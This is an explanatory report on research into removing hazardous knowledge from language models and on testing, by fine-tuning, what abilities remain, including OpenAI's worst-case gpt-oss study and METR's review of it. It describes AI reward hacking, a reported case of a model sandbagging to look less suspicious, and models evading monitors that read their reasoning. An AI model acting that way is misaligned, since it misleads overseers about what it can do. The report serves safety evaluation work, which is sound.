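Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients of the activations passing between layers. This also changes the corrections that reach earlier layers, and some ordinary parameters still learn from hazardous text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, calculated all the gradients normally and then set those of the ordinary parameters to zero. They call this selective gradient masking. It treats documents in three ways:

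| Document | Parameters used to predict the text | Parameters that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | all | reserved only |
| Labelled harmless | ordinary only | ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

Training on harmless documents with the reserved parameters switched off teaches the rest of the network to work without them. After training, the developer permanently sets these parameters to zero.

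### Why missed documents do less harm

Although a hazardous document that the labelling missed can change every parameter, it often does less harm than one that a filter missed. A small example shows why.

Suppose the model has to learn one hazardous fact. Its knowledge of the fact is r + f, where r is a weight in the ordinary part of the model, f is a weight in the reserved part, and a total of 1 means complete knowledge. Training on a document about the fact adds half the remaining error, (1 − r − f)/2, to each weight that the document is allowed to update.

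| Document | Error before | r after | f after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labelled hazardous | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second labelled hazardous | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Unlabelled hazardous | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Harmless, on another subject | – | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Deleting the reserved part leaves 0.125. If a developer had filtered out the two labelled documents instead, the model would have learned the fact from the missed document alone and ended with r = 0.5. With masking, the model had mostly learned the fact by the time it reached the missed document, so little error remained to correct. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

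The result depends on the order of the documents. If the missed document comes first, r and f both rise to 0.5, the model learns nothing more from the labelled documents, and deleting the reserved part leaves 0.5, which is no better than filtering. Real training mixes the documents, so the method depends on the reserved part learning the subject early.

Real networks seem to have a second form of protection that the example leaves out. When Shilov and colleagues switched off all masking in a trained model, text on the removed subject still produced larger relative updates in the reserved parameters than in the ordinary ones.

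They measured the leak in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. With a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After deletion it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked, whereas all of it would have leaked with a filter. The leak shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging but covers a very small range.

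The model was also worse at English. When 1% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, it finished training about as good at English as a model trained with a 99% effective filter was after 80% of its training.

### What deletion removed, and what it cost

The first language experiments by Cloud and colleagues gave mixed results. They trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from the fifth that mentioned trees, forests or woodland. Routing beat filtering when some of these stories were unlabelled, though the routed model got worse at the other stories as more data went through its reserved part. When every story was labelled, the filtered model was the most resistant to retraining on 64 forest stories. After a correction for its general weakness, the routed model was no more resistant than one treated with RMU, the unlearning method used on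 WMDP.

Their larger test, on a model with 700 million parameters, was closer to a real hazard. They routed just 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA". Deleting the reserved part damaged the model badly and raised its error more on ordinary web text than on WMDP's hazardous biology papers. They repaired it with 32 steps of training on web text and then retrained it on two hazardous papers. Perplexity was then about 20% higher than before deletion on hazardous biology and 3% higher on web text, so the removal was selective but fairly small.

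Shilov and colleagues did better when they tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For each kind of text, the table shows how much less training compute an ordinary model would need to predict the text equally badly. A negative figure means the model did better than the ordinary one. The filtered models sometimes did better because they spent the saved training on other subjects.

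| | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |
| Biology tokens needed to undo the removal | 85 million | 92 million | 92 million |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. A model unlearned with RMU regained its biology knowledge after retraining on 13 million tokens, a seventh of the number the masked model needed.

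Part of this resistance came from the masked model being slightly worse overall. Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to make general knowledge about equal. In that comparison, the masked model resisted retraining about as long as the weakly filtered one. It also regained some biology faster at the start, so some of the knowledge was probably only hidden. The researchers expect the method to be as vulnerable as filtering to an attacker who supplies the missing information in the prompt.

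Their models were orders of magnitude smaller than commercial models, and too weak for a meaningful score on WMDP. All the results come from how well the models predict text, which may not match what they can do.

### Several removable subjects in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026) developed the idea for companies that want to give different customers access to different abilities. Its method, GRAM, gives every layer of the network a small module for each sensitive subject. Training text on a subject always updates that subject's module but only sometimes updates the shared core. The developer can then switch each module on or off.

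The main experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for private code. The first three are real dual-use subjects, though the training texts were mostly published research papers. With complete labels, GRAM matched filtering on both removed and retained subjects. It also resisted retraining on about half a million tokens roughly as well as filtering did. The same retraining mostly reversed ordinary unlearning. Half a million tokens is a small attack, and a larger one should partly restore even a filtered subject.

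GRAM's advantage was clearest when half the training data had no labels. With its module off, the model predicted text on a removed subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. With filtering, the figure was 85%. In small models, predicting text on any subject depends mostly on a general grasp of language, so even the 60% figure overstates how much ability specific to the removed subject was left.

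The training took no more computing power than an ordinary run, and the modules added at most 10% to the active parameters in the layers they extended. Filtering would need five separate runs to produce the five versions the researchers compared. A simpler method, which trains the core on filtered data and then trains a small add-on for each subject, did about as well when every document had a label. But the add-ons interfered with one another when several were on, and the method did no better than filtering when half the labels were missing.

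The researchers trained only one GRAM model at the largest size, 5 billion parameters. They haven't tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which matters because developers run most safety tests after that stage. They expect building GRAM into a production model to take significant effort and add complexity that companies may prefer to avoid.

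Another follow-up, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), applies routing to an unwanted behaviour instead of a body of knowledge. It reports that routing eliminated reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by cheating, in a set of small test environments. Penalising the cheating failed in five of them, even when half the training examples offered no chance to cheat. The routed systems also trained on those examples, and the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement on the intended tasks.

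### Training a copy on an unlearned model's outputs

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) began by training one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they retrained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, which should worry evaluators.

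The two models would have scored almost the same on any test made of text like this, although one of them still had most of what it needed for Korean. The experiment also included a comparison with a model that had never learned the subject, which Li and colleagues lacked when they retrained their unlearned models.

Lee and colleagues also trained a third model, which started from random parameters, on the same English-only outputs. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model itself. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation. The model being copied is the teacher and the new one is the student. For each token, the student tries to minimise

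Σ p(w) · log(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the probability that the teacher gives to the next token w, q(w) is the student's probability, and the sum is over all possible tokens. The result is zero when the two agree completely.

Suppose a teacher model still knows Korean after unlearning, but gives every possible next token the same probability whenever it sees Korean text. A student model is then trained to match the teacher's outputs. If the student starts as a copy of the teacher, it can keep its Korean, because the training doesn't penalise knowledge that doesn't affect the output. If it starts from random parameters, it has no Korean to keep and can't learn any from the teacher's uniform guesses. When the teacher is badly unlearned, though, some Korean may still show in its outputs, and the student can learn it from them.

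Lee and colleagues tested this with three unlearning methods on two harmless subjects. They removed Korean from a model with 100 million parameters, and multiplication and division from one with 300 million. The best method for arithmetic lowered accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%. The unlearned models quickly regained the removed abilities when retrained. Copies distilled from them resisted retraining much better, in some cases nearly as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data, even at the most effective of ten learning rates. Distillation added a lot of computation, since each copy took as many training steps as the original model.

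### Trading computing power for resistance

To save computing power, Lee and colleagues damaged the unlearned model instead of starting again from nothing, and then repaired it by distillation. They calculated the student's starting parameters as

θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α determines how much of the unlearned model to destroy. With α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model, and with α = β = 1 it is completely random. A higher α made the student harder to retrain but required more distillation to restore its useful abilities. Shrinking the parameters without adding noise could also work.

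At the strongest setting, the student resisted retraining as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Training the student took 60% to 80% of the computing power needed to train the filtered-data model, and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Companies often distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones anyway, so unlearning the large model first would add little expense.

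The method's results were much less convincing on a model made for practical use. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter open model from Google, to remove the biology and cyber knowledge that WMDP measures. It made both unlearning methods they tried more resistant to retraining, but it also reduced the model's general knowledge. The trade-off was about as good as that of other methods designed to resist retraining.

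| α | MMLU score after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, a level that worked well in the small experiments, the repaired model did no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little training. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of what Google had used to train Gemma, whereas the small models had needed 20% to 35% of their original data at this setting. Matching that share for Gemma would take at least 1,300 times as much text. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody can be sure of it until someone runs the full experiment.

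*DUET* (2026), a later method, also uses distillation. Its teacher model withholds a subject because of a written instruction. On 500 questions about Harry Potter, a prompt to ignore earlier instructions largely undid that instruction's effect on the teacher but had little effect on the distilled model. This test did not involve retraining the distilled model.

### How far the removal spreads

Routing can also affect unlabelled material within the same subject or closely related to it. Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to a single position in a network's activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. In their virology test, removal raised the error on the hazardous text almost as much when the 20 routed tokens were excluded as when they were included.

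The Wikipedia experiment allows a rough estimate of how much suppressing biology also reduces ability in neighbouring subjects. Ability is measured here by the base-10 logarithm of the computing power an ordinary model would need to match it. Selective masking cut biology to 1% of the original computing power, a drop of 2.0, and cut medicine, chemistry and the environment to 62%, a drop of 0.21. The carry-over, which is the second drop divided by the first, was therefore about 0.10. The weak filter, which used the same biology labels, had a carry-over of about 0.02.

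Masking probably affects other subjects more because 90% of the articles on them were unlabelled, so the reserved parameters could absorb some medicine and chemistry along with the biology. This absorption helps remove hazardous knowledge from text that the labelling missed, but it also removes similar harmless knowledge.

Removing a model's ability in one dangerous subject appears to have almost no effect on its ability in others. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, GRAM predicted virology text about equally well whether the other three modules, including cybersecurity and nuclear physics, were on or off. A company selling access to separate subjects would want this, but it means that a low cybersecurity score after removal is a poor guide to the model's ability in virology.

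These experiments also don't show what would happen to a skill like exploit writing. A model can learn it from ordinary programming, so a module trained on cybersecurity papers might not contain it.

Removable modules make carry-over much easier to measure. An evaluator can run every test with a module on and again with it off, which shows the size of the cut and its effect on abilities outside the test without a second training run. The comparison is only fair if the complete model is good at the subject. But with the standard version of selective masking, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology before deletion as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. Deletion cut that figure to 1%. With looser masking, the figure was 70% before deletion and 12% after.

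## OpenAI's gpt-oss: fine-tuning a model to see what suppression left behind

Most models have no module that an evaluator can switch off and on to compare scores. The evaluator can instead fine-tune a copy of the model (train it further) on the ability in question, then measure how much the score rises and how much training that takes.

OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, a pair of language models it released in August 2025. Because it published the weights, it could not take them back if it had misjudged the risk.

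OpenAI had suppressed the models' dangerous abilities in two ways. Before training, it used the filter it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also cut several collections of biology text roughly in half. Later, it trained the models to refuse dangerous requests.

### What the worst-case versions could do

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of open models usually report how often the released version refuses, although a determined attacker can train the refusals away. Their team at OpenAI made one copy of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as they could in biology and another as capable as they could in hacking. They trained a third copy only to stop refusing. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions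 of dollars on computing but couldn't build a model this good from scratch. They did not try to improve the model's ability to do AI research, because the model was far from the threshold in that area.

The relevant threshold was High in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches it by giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. The table compares the biology copy with human experts, using figures from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

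| Biology test | Expert score | gpt-oss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on making a biological threat | about 20% | above |
| Virology troubleshooting | 40% (average) | above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | between the two |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | below both |
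| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | below |

Wallace and colleagues also compared the biology copy with o3, a stronger OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. The copy scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge but lower on their other internal biology tests. In the model card, which used the final version of gpt-oss, o3 scored higher on practical knowledge too. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the copy and o3 were about equal on average.

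The copy trained in hacking scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, and its gain over the original was within the margin of error. No model could complete an attack on a simulated network without help. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would give attackers something they couldn't already download. The fine-tuned copy generally did best among the open models on biology, but on most tests another open model was at or near the level of the original gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the competing models, so the real gap was probably smaller than the measured one. Two of those competitors, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out while OpenAI was still testing, which strengthened its case for release. However,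 Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps, each justified by this kind of comparison, could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

### What each kind of suppression had done

Refusal training had hidden an ability without removing it. The released model scored zero on the long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the biology copy scored above the experts. Most of the copy's improvement came from removing refusals and letting it search the web, which supplies facts the model may never have learned.

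Halving the biology text in gpt-oss's training data seems to have had very little effect on how well it did at biology. OpenAI's o4-mini was about as good as gpt-oss at general science and mathematics, and OpenAI had not reduced the biology text in o4-mini's training data in the same way. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing. They expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as one would expect given its general ability.

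This comparison concerns the halving, and doesn't isolate the effect of the weapons filter. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may gain little from training gpt-oss on more biology text, which is a reasonable guess because doubling the text made no visible difference to o4-mini. But the documents that the weapons filter removed are different material, and the team never added them back. They acknowledge that doing so might have raised the scores further. The worst case they measured therefore applies only to an attacker who doesn't have those documents.

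The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so the experiment had no refusals to remove. The model failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or abandoning a promising approach too early. More practice at hacking does little to fix such general weaknesses. Other methods of raising the model's score added at most four points.

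### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI invited SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to criticise the method. OpenAI adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. METR (2025) published its own account of the review.

METR focused much of its attention on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert standard, so a model's rating could depend heavily on it. METR asked OpenAI to check the test's reliability and to train the model on material closer to it. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had made models look better than they were. OpenAI corrected it, retested all the models and trained the biology copy specifically to find errors in lab procedures. It also added TroubleshootingBench, which scientists based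 on procedures they had used themselves and that weren't available online. The biology copy still scored below the experts on both tests, which is much stronger evidence that the model lacks this skill than a low score without that training would have been.

METR also asked OpenAI to separate failures caused by refusals from failures caused by lack of ability. OpenAI did so by reporting results for the copy trained only to stop refusing. Without those results, readers couldn't have told how much of the improvement came from further training in biology.

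OpenAI rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA for covering real laboratory problems imperfectly, arguing that this would leave a major gap. It also declined to test what an attacker could do by using a strong closed model and switching to gpt-oss whenever that model refused. OpenAI said closed models rarely refuse the harmless proxy tasks, so the test would reveal little about malicious requests.

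METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them with METR. Without the thresholds, readers can tell that gpt-oss did worse than o3 but not how far below High either model was.

The review was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. The reviewers received a draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini, and could question the researchers for an hour. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. OpenAI had METR delete a reference to an unpublished draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. SecureBio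 had more direct access because it also tested a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss.

### Measuring how much training it takes

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by uncovering an ability it already had or by teaching it a new one, and the amount of training needed helps to show which happened. The ability was latent if it comes back after a little training, and absent if the model needs about as much training as a similar model that never had it.

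Suppose two models each score 30% on a test of laboratory skill, and the capability threshold is 60%. Evaluators train both on practice tasks, along with a comparable model whose developers are known to have excluded the subject from the start.

| Model (invented figures) | Score before | Training needed to reach 60% | Share of what the third model needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 4 million tokens | 2% |
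| B | 30% | 180 million tokens | 90% |
| Never taught the subject | 30% | 200 million tokens | 100% |

A developer that reports only the first score makes A and B look equally safe. A better report would give A's score as "30%, or 60% after 4 million tokens of training" and include the third model's figure. Lee and colleagues found this kind of difference in their experiment with Korean.

The last column shows whether the ability was still there, and the one before it shows how much training someone would need to get it back. A generally capable model may learn a skill it never had with no more training than an attacker could manage. Both figures also depend on the evaluators' skill at training. If they choose poor settings, they will overestimate the training needed, so their figure is an upper limit on what a more skilled attacker would need.

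The third model is usually the hardest to obtain. A research team can train a small one, but a company is unlikely to build a second commercial-sized model just for comparison. The company could instead use smaller models to estimate the figure, or at least publish the amount of training so that others can judge it. Wallace and colleagues had no such comparison model, so their results can't show whether gpt-oss was weak at finding errors in lab procedures because it lacked the ability or because the ability was harder to bring out.

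Fine-tuning can also improve estimates of abilities that nobody tested. In the numerical model, a developer cuts the tested ability from 2.0 to 0.8, and a reader infers 0.64 for the untested one. If brief retraining brings the score back to 2.0, the evaluator has found the size of the cut without the developer's help. The estimate for the untested ability then rises to 1.6, which is correct if the cut didn't carry over to that ability. But if the retraining also taught the model something new and raised the score to 2.5, the same calculation would give an estimate of 2.0, which is too high.

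The method would be especially informative for Claude Opus 5. Evaluators could fine-tune a copy to write exploits, using a fixed amount of training, and measure how much of the gap to Mythos 5 it closed.

### When prompting a helpful-only model is enough

Fine-tuning a separate copy of a model for every dangerous skill is expensive, but a developer can reuse one helpful-only model for many tests. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains when this cheaper method is good enough. Evaluators must list the reasons a model might score below its ability on a test, then show that helpful-only training removes most of them and that the rest are unlikely.

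Helpful-only training removes reluctance to cause harm, for example, because that reluctance affects many kinds of request and a developer can train on a varied sample of them. Sandbagging is harder to remove because a model might deliberately do badly on only a few important tests. Helpful-only training may not include those tasks, in which case evaluators have to fine-tune the model on the particular ability.

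When Redwood Research published the post, its author didn't think models were capable of such selective sandbagging. That is less certain now. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a transcript from a test of AI research skill in which the model had several answers that scored unfairly well and submitted one of the lower-scoring ones to look less suspicious. A single transcript shows that the behaviour is possible but doesn't establish a habit.

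The same reasoning applies when a developer deliberately suppresses selected capabilities. If engineers train a model to be bad at writing exploits and then make a helpful-only version, which never refuses, that version will try to write the exploit and still do it badly. A helpful-only model is therefore enough when the developer has only taught refusals, but if the developer has reduced the skill itself, evaluators need targeted training to find out how much remains.

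Evaluators can look for warning signs before fine-tuning a model. The post suggests checking whether the model's scores follow the trend from earlier models and whether it does worse on harder problems, as expected.

### Separating practice tasks from test tasks

If evaluators train a model on the test questions, a high score may show only that it memorised them, so they need one set of tasks for training and another for the final score. Guidelines from METR describe how to do this. METR adds that outside evaluators may worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the particular tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and that active elicitation makes this harder.

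The guidelines sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Refusals, formatting mistakes and software faults are "spurious", and evaluators should correct them even during the final test, or count the attempt as a success. Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical subject is a "real" failure, which evaluators should try to fix on the practice tasks but must leave alone in the final test. Some fixes help with one kind of task and hurt with another, such as telling a model to check its work more carefully when it has limited time. Evaluators can treat the failures these fixes address as either spurious or real.

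A failure caused by a suppressed skill is hard to classify as real or spurious. In a transcript it looks like ignorance of the subject, which the guidelines count as a real failure, but a little training might fix it, as with a spurious failure. Evaluators will discover whether training restores the skill only if the practice set includes tasks that use it.

METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which shows an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the evaluators can't bring out an ability they know is there, they have little reason to trust a low score from another model. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

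In their hacking experiment, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on easier puzzles, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and saved the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

Even a clean, random split between training and test tasks can fail when there are few tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, only one of which concerns secret cooperation between AI systems. If that one is in the test set, a model that sandbags only on that task will never be trained against doing so.

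### What fine-tuning can't reveal

Fine-tuning a model on virology shows what it can do in virology but reveals little about its hacking ability, so a developer that suppressed both skills would have to run a separate experiment for each. OpenAI ran both for gpt-oss, but even the hacking practice set had gaps. For example, it covered cryptography well but included no real software flaws that were still unknown to defenders. Each further ability would need its own practice tasks, and evaluators can't write those for an ability nobody has thought to test.

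For some skills, evaluators have nothing suitable to train a model on. They can train it to copy a human expert, but this could lower its score if it does better with methods no human would use. They can instead reward good results, provided they can recognise them. This training will not bring out an approach that is more effective than the graders can recognise.

Training can also exaggerate an ability. Anthropic gives the example of testing whether a model can keep a secret from a monitor that reads its reasoning. Training the model against that monitor would teach it to evade the monitor, so the result would overstate what the model could do in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks a better experiment would train a hidden goal into the model and then check whether it reveals the goal during normal work.

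Cost limits how often developers will do any of this. The attacker in OpenAI's study had a computing budget of at least a million dollars, and the researchers also needed specialists to write tasks and establish human scores. A large company can afford that for one open-weight release, but it is much harder to repeat for every snapshot of every model in every dangerous subject.

### Fine-tuned testing and outside access in 2026

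In its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it did no fine-tuning-based elicitation for "most of these evaluations", referring to tests of whether the model could reason, keep secrets and carry out side tasks without its monitors noticing. This led some readers to claim that the company does no fine-tuning in its evaluations, but the statement doesn't cover the biology or cyber tests.

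The criticism is fair for the covert abilities. Anthropic searched for better prompts on SHADE-Arena, its main test of secret side tasks, and tried a version of the model trained to comply with harmful requests. Neither substantially raised the success rate, so ordinary refusals probably don't explain the low scores, but Anthropic accepts that it can't rule out sandbagging for other reasons. It considers sandbagging unlikely, partly because scores on the side tasks had risen plausibly from one model to the next. But Anthropic was surprised that the older Opus 4.6 did better than Mythos Preview on two other tests of covert ability.

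For biology, Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Opus 5, which addresses the problem of refusals. But this kind of testing would not restore knowledge that a developer had reduced through training.

A company that keeps its weights private has less reason to imitate an attacker who retrains the model, but it still relies on its safeguards being switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026 Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use. Such a lapse matters far more if the model has a latent dangerous ability than if it never had the ability.

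Anthropic (2025) gave METR, an outside evaluator, all the text it had removed from the public version of its first pilot risk report and asked whether the removals were appropriate. For the Mythos Preview report, it promised some external reviewers the same access. Such access can lead to criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion on that risk, and objected to the size and wording of a staff survey the report cited. METR also tests models itself. In September, Anthropic said METR's results for Claude Fable 5.1 were consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low.

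Reviewers can check the developer's argument if they can read an unredacted report, and the model's scores if they can prompt it. To find out whether a low-scoring model has a latent ability, they need permission to fine-tune a copy, or a developer willing to run the training they specify and share the results. Anyone can now fine-tune gpt-oss without permission, but only because OpenAI has already released the weights, a decision the tests were meant to inform.
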